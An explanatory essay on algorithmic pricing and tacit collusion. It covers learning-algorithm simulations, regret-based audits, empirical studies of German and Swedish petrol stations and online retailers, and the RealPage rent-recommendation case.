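An online marketplace can also make undercutting more attractive by choosing which products buyers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, examined a rule under which the platform shows only the cheapest sellers.

Suppose the platform shows only the cheapest seller and breaks ties at random. If *n* sellers all charge the monopoly price, each gets 1/*n* of the profit on average. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent gets almost all of it, so *D* is roughly *n* times *M*. Competition to be shown pushes prices down to cost, so *N* is zero. The threshold becomes (*nM* − *M*) / *nM*, or 1 − 1/*n*. This is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten, so the rule can break up collusion among impatient sellers but not among very patient ones.

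Johnson and colleagues tested the rule on two Q-learning programs with a δ of 0.95. Without steering, the programs charged 1.68 on average in the standard test market. Showing every buyer only the cheaper seller reduced prices by 7%, but buyers were about 7% worse off overall, because they lost the choice between two different products. In a second market, where the products were much closer substitutes, prices fell by 8% and buyers were 35% better off.

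A second rule rewards a price cut for longer. The cheapest seller wins the display and keeps it in later rounds, as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This weakens the punishment for cheating, since a rival can no longer take the customers back with a slightly lower price. If the margin is large enough, collusion in theory fails at any discount factor below 1. Any seller could make a small cut and keep nearly the whole market's profit for good, and no division of that profit could give every seller enough to keep it from cutting its price.

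In simulations, the second rule lowered prices far more than the first, and buyers' gains sometimes exceeded 75%. In the 2023 version of the study, Johnson and colleagues explain that rules of this kind stop the algorithms from sharing the profit by taking turns with buyers. But a platform has to want lower prices, and whether it gains from them depends on how it charges its sellers. The margin also has a drawback, because it can protect an established seller from a slightly cheaper newcomer.

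### Decades of practice

The most serious practical objection to these results is how long learning takes. Each round has to last long enough for customers to respond to the new price and for the seller to see its profit. At one round an hour, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a study in *Management Science*, objects that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on "timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". With a δ of 0.95, for example, profit 100 rounds ahead counts less than 1% as much as profit today, so profit after 850,000 rounds adds almost nothing to the discounted total the program is meant to maximize.

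Q-learning is slow partly because it updates only one cell at a time and does not treat 1.78 and 1.82 as similar prices. It is also slow because, as Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, both programs have to finish most of their experimenting before either can learn to collude, since a rival that is still setting random prices does not punish anything. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before the programs settle, but their chart of the main experiment covers more than a million rounds.

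A better reply is that a firm can train its program in simulation, where the same learning takes seconds, and then deploy it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, an experimental study from 2025, describes training a program against copies of itself as standard practice, and cites a finding that 27% of repricer companies report using self-learning algorithms. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat professional Go players, trained against copies of itself for weeks.

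But collusion, unlike skill at Go, requires a partner with matching habits. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs that had trained with different partners. The index immediately fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs then learned to coordinate again in less than a tenth of the original time, though at a somewhat lower level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) points out that this still took tens of thousands of rounds at live prices, during which the sellers gave up real profit. At one round an hour, 20,000 rounds is more than two years. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which trained programs stopped colluding and priced competitively when they met new opponents.

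Training in simulation therefore only partly resolves the objection when firms train their programs separately. It would resolve more of it if competing sellers bought copies of one program that the supplier had trained against each other, because the copies would start out with matching strategies.

Faster learning methods also help programs reach high prices. Frick used a more modern algorithm that applies what it learns about one price to similar prices and experiments most where it is least certain. Two such programs could reach a collusive outcome in the test market within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of simulations, the punishments they had learned made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut was profitable, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

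Nearly all of these experiments pair programs of the same type, but real sellers cannot assume that their rivals use the same type. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a Q-learner with a large language model. The language model tried to establish a cooperative price, but the Q-learner did not respond, and no lasting collusion followed. Lee, however, found that combining language models from different providers did not by itself reduce collusion.

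## High prices without threats or punishment

Most economists reserve the word "collusion" for behaviour that relies on the threat of punishment. People also use it more loosely for any price above the competitive level, however the sellers arrived at it. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts on their programs because they could not tell from a high price alone which kind of collusion they had found. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "spurious collusion" for high prices that do not rest on a collusive strategy. Learning programs sometimes reach such prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible.

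*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that high prices harm consumers whatever process inside the programs produced them. But the cause affects how long high prices are likely to last. Prices that are high because of a program's mistake may fall once one seller gets better software, but where the threat of punishment keeps prices high, better software may only make the punishment more reliable.

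### Three ways to miss a profitable price cut

Suppose the two widget merchants can charge only $18 or $22, and their programs keep no record of past prices, so neither can punish the other.

| A's price | A's daily profit if B charges $18 | A's daily profit if B charges $22 |
|---|---|---|
| $18 | $128 | $160 |
| $22 | $96 | $144 |

A earns more by charging $18 than $22, whatever B charges, and the same holds for B. But both earn more if both charge $22 than if both charge $18. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each make the best choice for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A program given the profit table would charge $18, but a learning program has to estimate these profits from experience, and its estimates can be wrong in several ways.

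A pricing program may explore too little. Suppose A's program tried $18 early on, while B was also charging $18, and recorded a profit of $128. Later both programs happen to charge $22 and earn $144. If A's program has stopped experimenting by then, it will not try $18 again, even though that price would now earn $160. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated simple programs that bought and sold energy stored in batteries. The programs quickly made decisions that looked collusive, and the researchers showed that imperfect exploration, rather than great sophistication, could be the cause. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, note that programs of this type did not reach high prices when they could explore fully.

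Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the best-known experiments, the Q-learning simulations of 2020, in detail and raised similar doubts. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), they concluded that the simulations did not give enough evidence that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies. The published version of Den Boer and his colleagues' paper, *Artificial Collusion*, also objects that the result depends on competitors committing to the same algorithm. Still, a missed price cut does not easily explain why the programs retaliated when the experimenters forced one of them to undercut. The objection seems stronger as a reason to doubt that real firms would reach the same result.

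A second source of error is learning only from the price charged. When both merchants charge $22, A's program updates its estimate for $22 but not the one for $18. If it had a good model of demand, it could also work out that $18 would have earned $160 that day, and update both. The estimate for $18 would then always end up higher, and both programs would settle on $18. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied this difference in simulated markets. In Lee's summary, whether a program learns from the profits it could have earned at other prices determines whether prices end up competitive. To learn this way, a seller needs to know how customers would have responded to a price it did not charge.

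Two programs may also test the same prices at the same time. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai simulated sellers that used Upper Confidence Bound, a method that charges the price with the highest average profit so far, after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. The method involves no random choices, so if both merchants run identical copies from the same starting point, they test $18 and $22 on the same days. Each records $128 at $18 and $144 at $22, but never the $160 from undercutting, so $22 looks better. This is probably the most fragile of these mistakes, since anything that made the programs test different prices on the same day would reveal the profit from undercutting.

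### Programs whose estimates become linked

Even programs that experiment at random can fall into step. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling. Applied to the widget merchants, and ignoring future profits, it works like this:

1. Both programs charge $22, and each has an estimate for $22 of about $144.
2. Occasional tests of $18 earn $160, so the estimates for $18 slowly rise until one program switches to it.
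3. The other program now earns only $96 at $22, and soon switches too.
4. Both earn $128 at $18, and their estimates for $18 fall.
5. The programs now rarely try $22, so their estimates for it have hardly changed since the good times. It looks better again, and both return to it.

The programs don't communicate or remember who undercut whom. Their estimates move together because each one's profit depends on what the other is doing.

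Banchio and Mantegazza proved a version of this for Q-learning in a simpler prisoner's dilemma. Two players have $2 each and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If *g* is 1.8, each gets $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. A player who keeps the money while the other invests gets $3.80, and the investor gets $1.80, so keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does.

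The programs choose at random with probability ε and otherwise make the choice with the higher estimate. They always learn to keep their money if

ε ≥ 1 − √((2 − *g*) / *g*)

If ε is below a threshold that depends on *g*, the programs may settle into a cycle in which they invest at least half the time, depending on their initial estimates. The threshold is about 18% for *g* = 1.2 and 67% for *g* = 1.8, so in the second case a program would have to choose at random two-thirds of the time to be sure of avoiding the cycle. The proof assumes that both programs start with the same estimates and that learning is continuous. In simulations with step-by-step learning and ε at 10%, the programs also cooperated in irregular cycles when *g* was high.

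Coupled high prices pass the first two tests for an emergent outcome. Nobody designed the programs to produce them, and either program would learn to charge $18 against a shop that always charged $22. The programs are less clearly a reasonable choice for their owners, because a better program would earn more.

A designer can remove this kind of error, which is one practical reason to distinguish it from punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza show that coupling disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, however often it takes each one. A marketplace can help by giving sellers enough information about the results other choices would have produced. Owners have a reason to fix the error, but a supplier that sells the same program to both merchants has less. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated programs exploit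 the seemingly collusive ones, which gives owners that reason.

### Regret and swap regret

Some learning methods come with a guarantee against persistent mistakes of this kind. A seller's regret is the extra profit per round that it could have earned by charging one fixed price throughout, if its rivals' prices had stayed as they were. Swap regret is the extra profit it could have earned by replacing each price it used with another one, such as $19 wherever it charged $20. Over *T* rounds, with *p*<sub>t</sub> as the seller's price in round *t* and *u*<sub>t</sub>(*p*) as the profit that price *p* would have earned in that round,

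regret = max<sub>p</sub> (1/*T*) Σ [*u*<sub>t</sub>(*p*) − *u*<sub>t</sub>(*p*<sub>t</sub>)]

swap regret = max<sub>σ</sub> (1/*T*) Σ [*u*<sub>t</sub>(σ(*p*<sub>t</sub>)) − *u*<sub>t</sub>(*p*<sub>t</sub>)]

where σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to every price. A no-regret learner is a program whose regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by, whatever its rivals do. A no-swap-regret learner gives the same guarantee for swap regret.

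Suppose merchant B charges $18 on Monday and $22 on Tuesday, and merchant A charges $18 and then $20.

| A's prices | Monday's profit | Tuesday's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18, then $20 (what A did) | $128 | $160 | $288 |
| $18 on both days | $128 | $160 | $288 |
| $19 on both days | $126 | $162 | $288 |
| $20 on both days | $120 | $160 | $280 |
| $18, then $19 in place of $20 | $128 | $162 | $290 |

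No single whole-dollar price would have earned more than $288, so A has no regret. But it could have earned $2 more by charging $19 whenever it charged $20, so its swap regret is $1 a day.

Because of that gap, the weaker measure can fail to detect high prices. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have costs of 10 and 20 cents, and buyers value each product at anything from nothing to a dollar. The competitive prices are about 50 and 55 cents, but both sellers charge 66, except that the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 50 cents or less and charges them 30. With 1,000 buyers, the first seller earns about $178 on average. Its best single price, 52 cents, would have earned about $177, so it has no regret by the weaker measure. But it would have earned about $191 by charging 60 cents wherever it charged 66.

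If every seller's swap regret vanishes, prices settle into an equilibrium of the one-round game, where threats are impossible because there is no later round. In the markets Hartline and colleagues study, these prices are competitive. Ordinary no-regret learning does not guarantee competitive prices in general, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two learners using methods from a large family of common no-regret algorithms also reach them in a simple market.

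### Why harmless-looking programs can still keep prices high

These results suggest a simple way to keep pricing programs safe, which is to allow only those that make no threats and learn well. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Prices stay above the competitive level only if sellers punish undercutting or if at least one of them fails to maximise its own profit.
2. A program that ignores its rival's prices cannot punish undercutting, and a no-swap-regret learner contains no instruction to do so.
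3. A seller is not failing to maximise its profit if no other program would earn it more against the same rival.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that two sellers whose programs meet these conditions need not end up with competitive prices.

In the basic market, goods cost nothing to supply, and buyers will pay up to $1 and all choose the cheaper seller. The monopoly price is $1 and the competitive price is close to zero. One seller uses a no-regret learner. The other picks its price at random each round, with the same probabilities regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

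Suppose first that the random seller is equally likely to charge any price from zero to $1. If the learner charges *p*, it undercuts the random seller with probability 1 − *p*, so it earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. The learner settles at 50 cents, where this average is highest. It then earns 25 cents a round and the random seller earns 12.5 cents. Buyers pay 37.5 cents on average, although neither seller has threatened the other.

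The random seller can do much better by choosing different probabilities. Suppose it charges more than *p* with probability *c*/*p*, for every *p* between *c* and $1. The learner then earns an average of *p* × *c*/*p* = *c* at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the probabilities makes a price just below $1 its best choice. The random seller makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, and earns *c* × ln(1/*c*) on average. This average is highest when *c* is 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 37 cents a round, and buyers pay about 74 cents. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figures numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They proved only a much weaker result for every case. For a seller that picks all prices with equal probability, the proof guarantees an average profit of only about one cent.

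If the learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other program, so the first premise is false. Prices can also stay high because one seller has committed to a pattern of prices and the other has learned the best response to it.

Whether the first premise fails depends on what it means to maximise profit. The learner charges about 98 cents, so the random seller could make every sale at 97 cents. It earns only 37 cents a round, which leaves it with a regret of about 60 cents a round. If maximising means choosing the best price given the prices the rival actually charged, the random seller fails badly and the first premise stands. But if it charged 97 cents every round, the learner would soon lower its price. A seller that takes this into account does best by keeping its random prices, and this sense of "maximise" is the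 one that matters to its profits.

If the other seller always undercut the learner, the learner would lower its prices because lower prices had become more profitable. One could still call this reaction a threat, but the same learner prices competitively against another of its kind. The result extends to markets where the more expensive seller keeps some customers, as long as customers are sensitive enough to price. However, it assumes that total sales do not fall as prices rise, and this assumption favours high prices.

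Quanta Magazine reports that two of the researchers, Natalie Collina and Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, realised that the learner's owner had no reason to switch programs on noticing that a competitor was profiting at its expense. They had at first expected the owner to switch. A fixed pattern of prices might also be a natural choice for a seller on a site like Amazon. The best pattern is so odd that few sellers would find it by accident, but many cruder patterns also lead to high prices.

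### Auditing sellers by their regret

A regulator that banned only programs that retaliate would therefore miss both the spurious kind of collusion and the fixed pattern. The law usually requires an agreement, which would be no easier to find. Hartline and colleagues propose to test each seller's results instead. A seller passes if its swap regret is low, so it can comply whatever its rivals do, and the regulator does not need to see its code. They argue that testing a program on simulated markets would be less reliable, because a developer could hide the conditions in which it colludes, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from test laboratories.

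For the audit, the program records the probability it gave each price, the price it charged and how much it sold. The regulator must estimate how much the seller would have sold at the prices it did not charge. Suppose a program charges $19 in 5% of rounds and sells 18 widgets each time. The regulator counts each of those rounds as 18 / 0.05 = 360 widgets and every other round as zero, so the average is 18, the correct figure. The regulator adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and fails the seller if the total is too high.

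This takes a lot of data. Suppose a program has ten possible prices and charges each at least 2% of the time. The formula requires about 1.7 billion rounds, or more than 50 years at one round a second, to bring the margin of error down to 5% of the highest price with 95% confidence. The formula is cautious, so fewer rounds might be enough in practice. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, accept that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales. Their version no longer requires a program to try every price. Where data are missing, it assumes the result that makes the seller look worst.

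Costs are a harder problem because a high price can be right for a seller with high costs. The regulator may know only a range of possible costs, and the audit assumes the cost in that range most favorable to the seller. Hartline and colleagues ran two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The programs usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012, so it would fail an audit with a threshold of 0.006. If the regulator considered a cost of 0.30 plausible, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. The researchers propose investigating what costs are reasonable in each market, which would make the audit less simple than an automatic test.

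A seller who is merely bad at pricing can also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good programs are easy to get and a firm has no sound business reason to use a poor one. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the fixed-pattern result, told Quanta Magazine that one way to have regret "is just to be kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal. A small shop that rarely changes its prices could have high regret without harming anyone.

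The audit would catch the fixed pattern if it covered both sellers. The learner would pass, but the seller using the fixed pattern would have a regret of 60 cents on a $1 product, which would be easy to detect. If the audit covered only the learner, or if the other seller set its prices by hand, prices could stay high. Jason Hartline, who would ban all pricing programs except no-swap-regret learners, concedes that his solution would not prevent every bad outcome when such programs compete with people. He does not call those outcomes collusion because he thinks collusion requires two participants.

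## Evidence from petrol stations and online shops

The audit that Hartline and colleagues propose needs sellers' private records, but economists who study real markets usually have only the prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe three obstacles. Outsiders rarely see which sellers use pricing software. Sellers who buy it also differ from those who don't. For example, a station with a good manager may both buy software and earn more. And software can raise profits without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better. There is also little public data on language-model agents because firms began to price with them only recently, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* noted in January 2026.

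German petrol stations are useful to study because their prices are public. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a federal office within a minute, and apps and websites pass the prices on to drivers. The rule was meant to increase competition, but it also lets pricing programs detect every rival's price cut almost at once. That makes tacit collusion easier, because no station can undercut the others without being noticed.

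### Guessing which stations had bought software

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied about 16,000 German petrol stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They had no list of stations using AI pricing software, so they looked for stations whose pricing habits changed abruptly around the summer of 2017, when the software reached German stations according to a trade magazine.

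They tracked three measures for each station: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a nearby rival. For each measure, they tested every week for a structural break and kept the week with the strongest evidence. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two measures had breaks within four weeks of each other. By this definition, 3,323 stations were adopters, and more than half of the breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a break in how often they changed prices went from six changes a day to nine, and those with a break in reaction time went from 64 minutes to 54.

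The stations that adopted the software were already in denser areas with more competitors before 2017, so simply comparing them with other stations could mislead. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can spread the software by paying for training and equipment, and it presumably doesn't base that decision on one station's local troubles. This predictor, which economists call an instrument, helps separate the software's effect from a particular station's reasons for wanting it.

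### Margins rose where both stations adopted

A station's margin here is its price minus taxes and the regional wholesale price. It averaged 8.3 cents a litre at stations without the software.

| Situation | Estimated change in margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no rival in its postcode | +0.3 (could be zero) |
| Adopter with at least one rival | +0.9 |
| Postcode with two stations, one adopts | −0.8 (could be zero) |
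| Postcode with two stations, both adopt | +3.2 |
| Both adopted, first six months | +0.6 (could be zero) |
| Both adopted, next six months | +1.2 (weak evidence) |
| Both adopted, after a year | +3.9 |

The 3.2 cents is a rise of about 38%. The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), also covers markets with three stations and finds higher margins there only if all three adopt. It replaces the size of price changes with reactions to oil prices and to the weather. *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader* (Friberg, 2024), a report for the Swedish Competition Authority, gives the published version's estimate for markets where every station adopted as 3.1 cents, or 36%.

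Better forecasting alone does not easily explain the pattern, since it would also benefit a station without rivals. The delay is also evidence against the explanation that the programs were merely bad at competing, because their margins should then have been high from the start and fallen as they improved.

Once both stations in a pair had adopted pricing software, the chance that one answered the other's price cut with its own cut within five minutes rose by about 18 percentage points. Responses to price increases showed no similar change. In pairs without software, the station that was usually more expensive was the cheaper one on about three days in 30, but this almost stopped after both adopted. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival immediately cuts its price too.

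If the findings are right, the higher margins clearly meet one condition for an emergent outcome, because no single station's program raised them on its own. It is less clear that nobody designed the programs to raise margins, since at least one supplier advertised avoiding price wars as a benefit.

### How much the German result can bear

The 3.2-cent estimate comes from only about 100 pairs of stations. In 69 pairs the second station adopted after the first, and in about 30 both appeared to adopt in the same month. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

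The result also depends heavily on the instrument. When the researchers simply compared adopters with other stations, margins hardly changed. They think this comparison hides the effect because stations chose when to adopt. But the instrument is built from the same guesses about who adopted. A brand that told its stations in 2017 to reprice more often and aim for higher margins, without buying new software, would look much like a brand that had bought it. However, such an order should have raised a station's margins whatever its nearby rival did. To fit the data, price rises would have to have lasted only where both brands attempted them, which would be tacit collusion between head offices.

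The evidence is weakest on which software the stations used. The three habits came from the marketing of a2i Systems, a Danish supplier, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, contrary to what the trade magazine reported. Friberg points out that many of the German programs may have followed fixed rules rather than learned. At nine price changes a day, a station makes only about 3,300 changes a year, far too few for Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues to learn to collude without prior training.

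People, rather than the pricing programs, could have learned to raise prices. Human price-fixing cartels have also taken years to do so, as vitamin makers did in the 1990s. One supplier says that 80% to 90% of station owners keep its program's default settings, which makes it less likely that the owners did the learning, but head offices or the supplier still could have.

The data also don't show whether two neighbouring stations had the same supplier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* suggests that coordination may require competitors to use similar programs, and cites the German result as a hint of this, but two quite different programs that both match price cuts could produce the same margins. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would help to settle the question. For now, the German study is good evidence that software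 weakened competition between neighbouring stations, fair evidence that it did so through fast retaliation, and poor evidence that an AI discovered the strategy by itself.

### Swedish stations with known dates

Swedish fuel companies had to answer the authority's questions, so Friberg knew when one chain had switched on AI pricing at each of eight stations in 2022. He compared those stations with the chain's other stations until August 2023.

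The programs changed prices 286 times a month, against 33 without AI, and in much smaller steps. The median price rise shrank from 29 öre to one öre, a hundredth of a krona. Margins fell by 11 to 14 öre a litre, a little over one euro cent. This is the opposite of the German result, but the two do not necessarily conflict. Seven of the eight stations had used AI for less than a year when the data ended or the trial stopped, and in Germany the clear rise came only after a year. Friberg also warns that programs may behave differently once they face other programs, and in this study only one chain was using AI.

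The lower margins may not have saved drivers much. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, reports that the AI stations charged relatively more in the afternoon, when demand peaked. His averages do not weight prices by the amount of petrol sold, so they could overstate the savings. The trial shows that AI pricing need not raise margins at first, but it provides little evidence about what happens when neighbouring stations adopt it too.

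Pricing programs with fixed rules were already common in Sweden. Three of the four big chains used them, and two of those three had the same supplier. In places with only two stations within ten minutes' drive, stations with such programs responded to price cuts faster than stations where people set the price. Fast responses are one of the conditions that support tacit collusion. But Friberg found only small differences between pairs of stations that shared a supplier and pairs that did not, and he could not compare margins before and after the programs were adopted because they were already in use when his data began.

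### Five sellers of allergy medicine

MacKay and Weinstein (2022) imagine a shopper who finds the same pack of Allegra, an allergy medicine, for $17, $14 and $13 on three websites. All three prices could be above the competitive level, even though the $13 offer looks competitive. Brown and MacKay (2019) explain in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* how this can happen without collusion.

"Competition in Pricing Algorithms", by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, uses hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers of these products. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one did so once a day, and two did so once a week, early on Sunday morning. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed a price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

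The widget merchants show why a difference in speed can matter. Suppose merchant A reprices every hour and merchant B every week. Whatever B charges, A's program picks the price that earns A the most, which works out at $13.50 plus a quarter of B's price. B can count on this:

1. If B adds a dollar and A stands still, B sells two fewer widgets a day.
2. But A's program will add 25 cents, which sends some customers back, so B loses only 1.75.
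3. Raising the price therefore costs B less than it would if both merchants chose at the same moment. B's best price is $18.57, and A answers with $18.14.

Both prices are above the competitive $18. B earns $128.55 a day and A earns $132.60, up from $128 each. A, the faster seller, charges less and earns more, as in Brown and MacKay's theory. A's program always sets the most profitable price given B's current price, so A isn't punishing B. B avoids cutting its price because it can predict A's response.

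The effect is small in this example but grows if the program follows B's price more closely. If A's program matched B's price, B would lose one sale for each extra dollar, and its best price would be $22, the monopoly price. A would then earn $144, although it could make $162 for a while by dropping to $19. The high price lasts only because A is committed to using the matching program. Brown and MacKay show that when every seller's program responds to its rivals, such simple rules can support even the monopoly price.

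This gives a second explanation for the German result. Two stations that reliably match each other's cuts within minutes may have no reason to cut, even if neither program has learned to punish. Brown and MacKay accept that the German mechanism could be either collusion or a commitment to match cuts. Their account of unequal speeds fits the German case poorly, though, because margins there did not change when only one station adopted an algorithm.

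Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised the five retailers' average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. Both figures come from a model fitted to the data, which compares actual prices with those the retailers would have charged if they had all set prices at the same time. The price gaps are weaker evidence than they look, since a fast retailer may also have lower costs and a slow one may have more loyal customers. But the data show the fast retailers' reactions, and the mechanism requires little else. Brown and MacKay note that the mechanism could make collusion less likely, because sellers who already earn more without colluding have less to fear from a price war.

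Sellers can also pay for faster repricing. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown cite Repricer.com, which charged $249 a month for reacting to rivals within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly repricing. Two sellers in the same market can therefore use the same supplier but reprice at different speeds.

A petrol case supports the idea that being unable to react can keep prices up. After companies settled an antitrust case over shared price data, one of them lost access to detailed, frequently updated information on its rivals' prices while the others kept it. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition then weakened. They argue that a company that cannot see its rivals' moves is committed to its own price, much like the weekly retailer. The case involved data, not pricing software, but it suggests that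 taking information away from one seller can raise prices.

### Repricers that push the price back up

Amazon's outside sellers are harder to study than five large retailers because there are so many of them. In 2016, Chen, Mislove and Wilson looked for sellers whose prices closely tracked a target, such as the lowest price for the same product, and found that repricing software was widespread. As in the German study, they inferred the use of software from sellers' behaviour. They could therefore have mistaken a person who copied the lowest price every day for a program, or missed a program that followed a less obvious rule.

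Musolff, in a 2022 study of Amazon, described how some repricers escape the kind of undercutting that Gregory saw among used-book sellers by periodically raising their price so that rivals follow. Suppose two sellers, each with a floor of $11, keep undercutting each other, so that the lower price falls by 25 cents an hour. If neither raises its price, both end up at about $11 and stay there. Now suppose one seller's program jumps to $20 every midnight. The other's program is set to stay 25 cents below its rival, so it goes up to $19.75, and the undercutting starts again. The lower price then averages about $17 over the day.

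Lee describes Musolff's patterns as consistent with tacit collusion. They resemble the cycles in Klein's simulations, where one program repeatedly bore the cost of raising its price first. But in this example the increase works without any threat, because the rival's rule raises its price in response. The program also doesn't have to learn the strategy, since a person can write the midnight reset into it. If that person expected rivals' repricers to follow, the higher price is not an emergent outcome, even though the rival's owner never agreed to it and may not have noticed.

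## RealPage and rents set with shared data

RealPage, a software company in Texas, recommends rents to many American landlords who compete for the same tenants. Its programs suggest a rent for each type of flat every day, based partly on private data about other landlords' leases. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the US market for such software.

The complaint reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how the programs worked. It quotes internal documents and testimony, but it is the plaintiffs' case, and RealPage settled with the department in November 2025, before its claims could be tested at trial. RealPage's own descriptions of its software agree with the complaint on some points and contradict it on others.

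### From private leases to a daily rent

Public listings show the asking rents for vacant flats, but not the rents tenants eventually agreed to pay or anything about renewals. Landlords who used RealPage's YieldStar program, or its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), gave RealPage data on both. Each night RealPage collected the rent after discounts and the length of every lease, along with the number of people who had visited or applied. The two programs covered about 3 million flats, but RealPage had data on more than 16 million because landlords who bought its other products also agreed to share theirs.

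According to the complaint, the programs then worked in five steps:

1. They chose a set of similar buildings nearby and calculated a smoothed lowest and highest rent among them for each floor plan, a group of flats with much the same layout.
2. They forecast how many leases the landlord should be signing and compared this with the actual number.
3. If leasing was ahead or behind, they estimated how many leases each possible rent would win or lose, and recommended a change.
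4. If leasing was on track but the other buildings' rents had risen, they recommended an increase anyway, to keep the building's place in the range.
5. Once the manager had set a rent for the floor plan, they adjusted it for each flat's features, how long it had been empty and when the new lease would end.

The last step used rivals' data even when the manager had rejected the recommendation. If many flats in the area were due to become vacant in twelve months, a setting called market seasonality raised the rent on a twelve-month lease, which nudged tenants towards eleven or thirteen months. This adjustment could raise a rent but never lower it.

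RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) describes a tool that relies more on a building's own data. It says that the building's vacancies determine whether its rent should change, and that other landlords' rents, in anonymous aggregate, only help determine by how much. RealPage also wrote that the software had no data on how many flats were available elsewhere, and that it recommended increases only when demand exceeded supply. Both statements conflict with the market seasonality setting and the fourth step, if the complaint describes them correctly.

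RealPage also sold an older program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought in 2017. LRO users mostly entered their rivals' rents by hand each week, after looking them up on public websites or asking the rivals.

### How freely landlords could refuse

Each morning a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's or enter a different one. The manager could accept all the recommendations at once, but had to write a business reason for rejecting any of them. A RealPage pricing adviser read these reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. Some landlords had their own staff do the adviser's job after RealPage trained them.

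Landlords could also set the program to accept its own recommendations automatically, by default for rent changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn this setting on with a limit of 0%, at which the program accepted no changes. The adviser then only had to persuade them to raise the limit.

RealPage (2024) replied that landlords had complete discretion, were never punished for refusing, and accepted recommendations at rates "far lower than has been falsely alleged". But in a 2022 document, RealPage had said it was common for a landlord to follow them in about 80% to 95% of decisions. The complaint's main figure is much lower. Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords set a rent within 1% of the recommendation 40% to 50% of the time. Nearly 60% of rents were within 2.5% and more than 85% within 5%.

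The wider bands are weak evidence that landlords follow the recommendations. If the software recommends $2,000 for a flat, a landlord could charge $1,900 and still be within 5%. Multifamily Insiders' *Playing Telephone with Multifamily Revenue Management*, an industry rebuttal, adds that most recommendations are small and uncontroversial, so high acceptance is to be expected. A landlord who never looked at the software might also set rents close to its recommendations on most days.

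### Why rivals' leases can raise a rent without coordination

Better information can raise rents even if the program accounts for only one landlord's revenue. For example, a hypothetical landlord has ten empty flats and can charge $2,000 or $2,100 a month for each. Which rent brings in more revenue depends on how many empty flats its rivals have, and the landlord can't learn that from public listings.

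| Rival buildings | Monthly revenue at $2,000 | Monthly revenue at $2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly full | $20,000 (10 flats let) | $21,000 (10 flats let) |
| Many empty flats | $20,000 (10 flats let) | $14,700 (7 flats let) |

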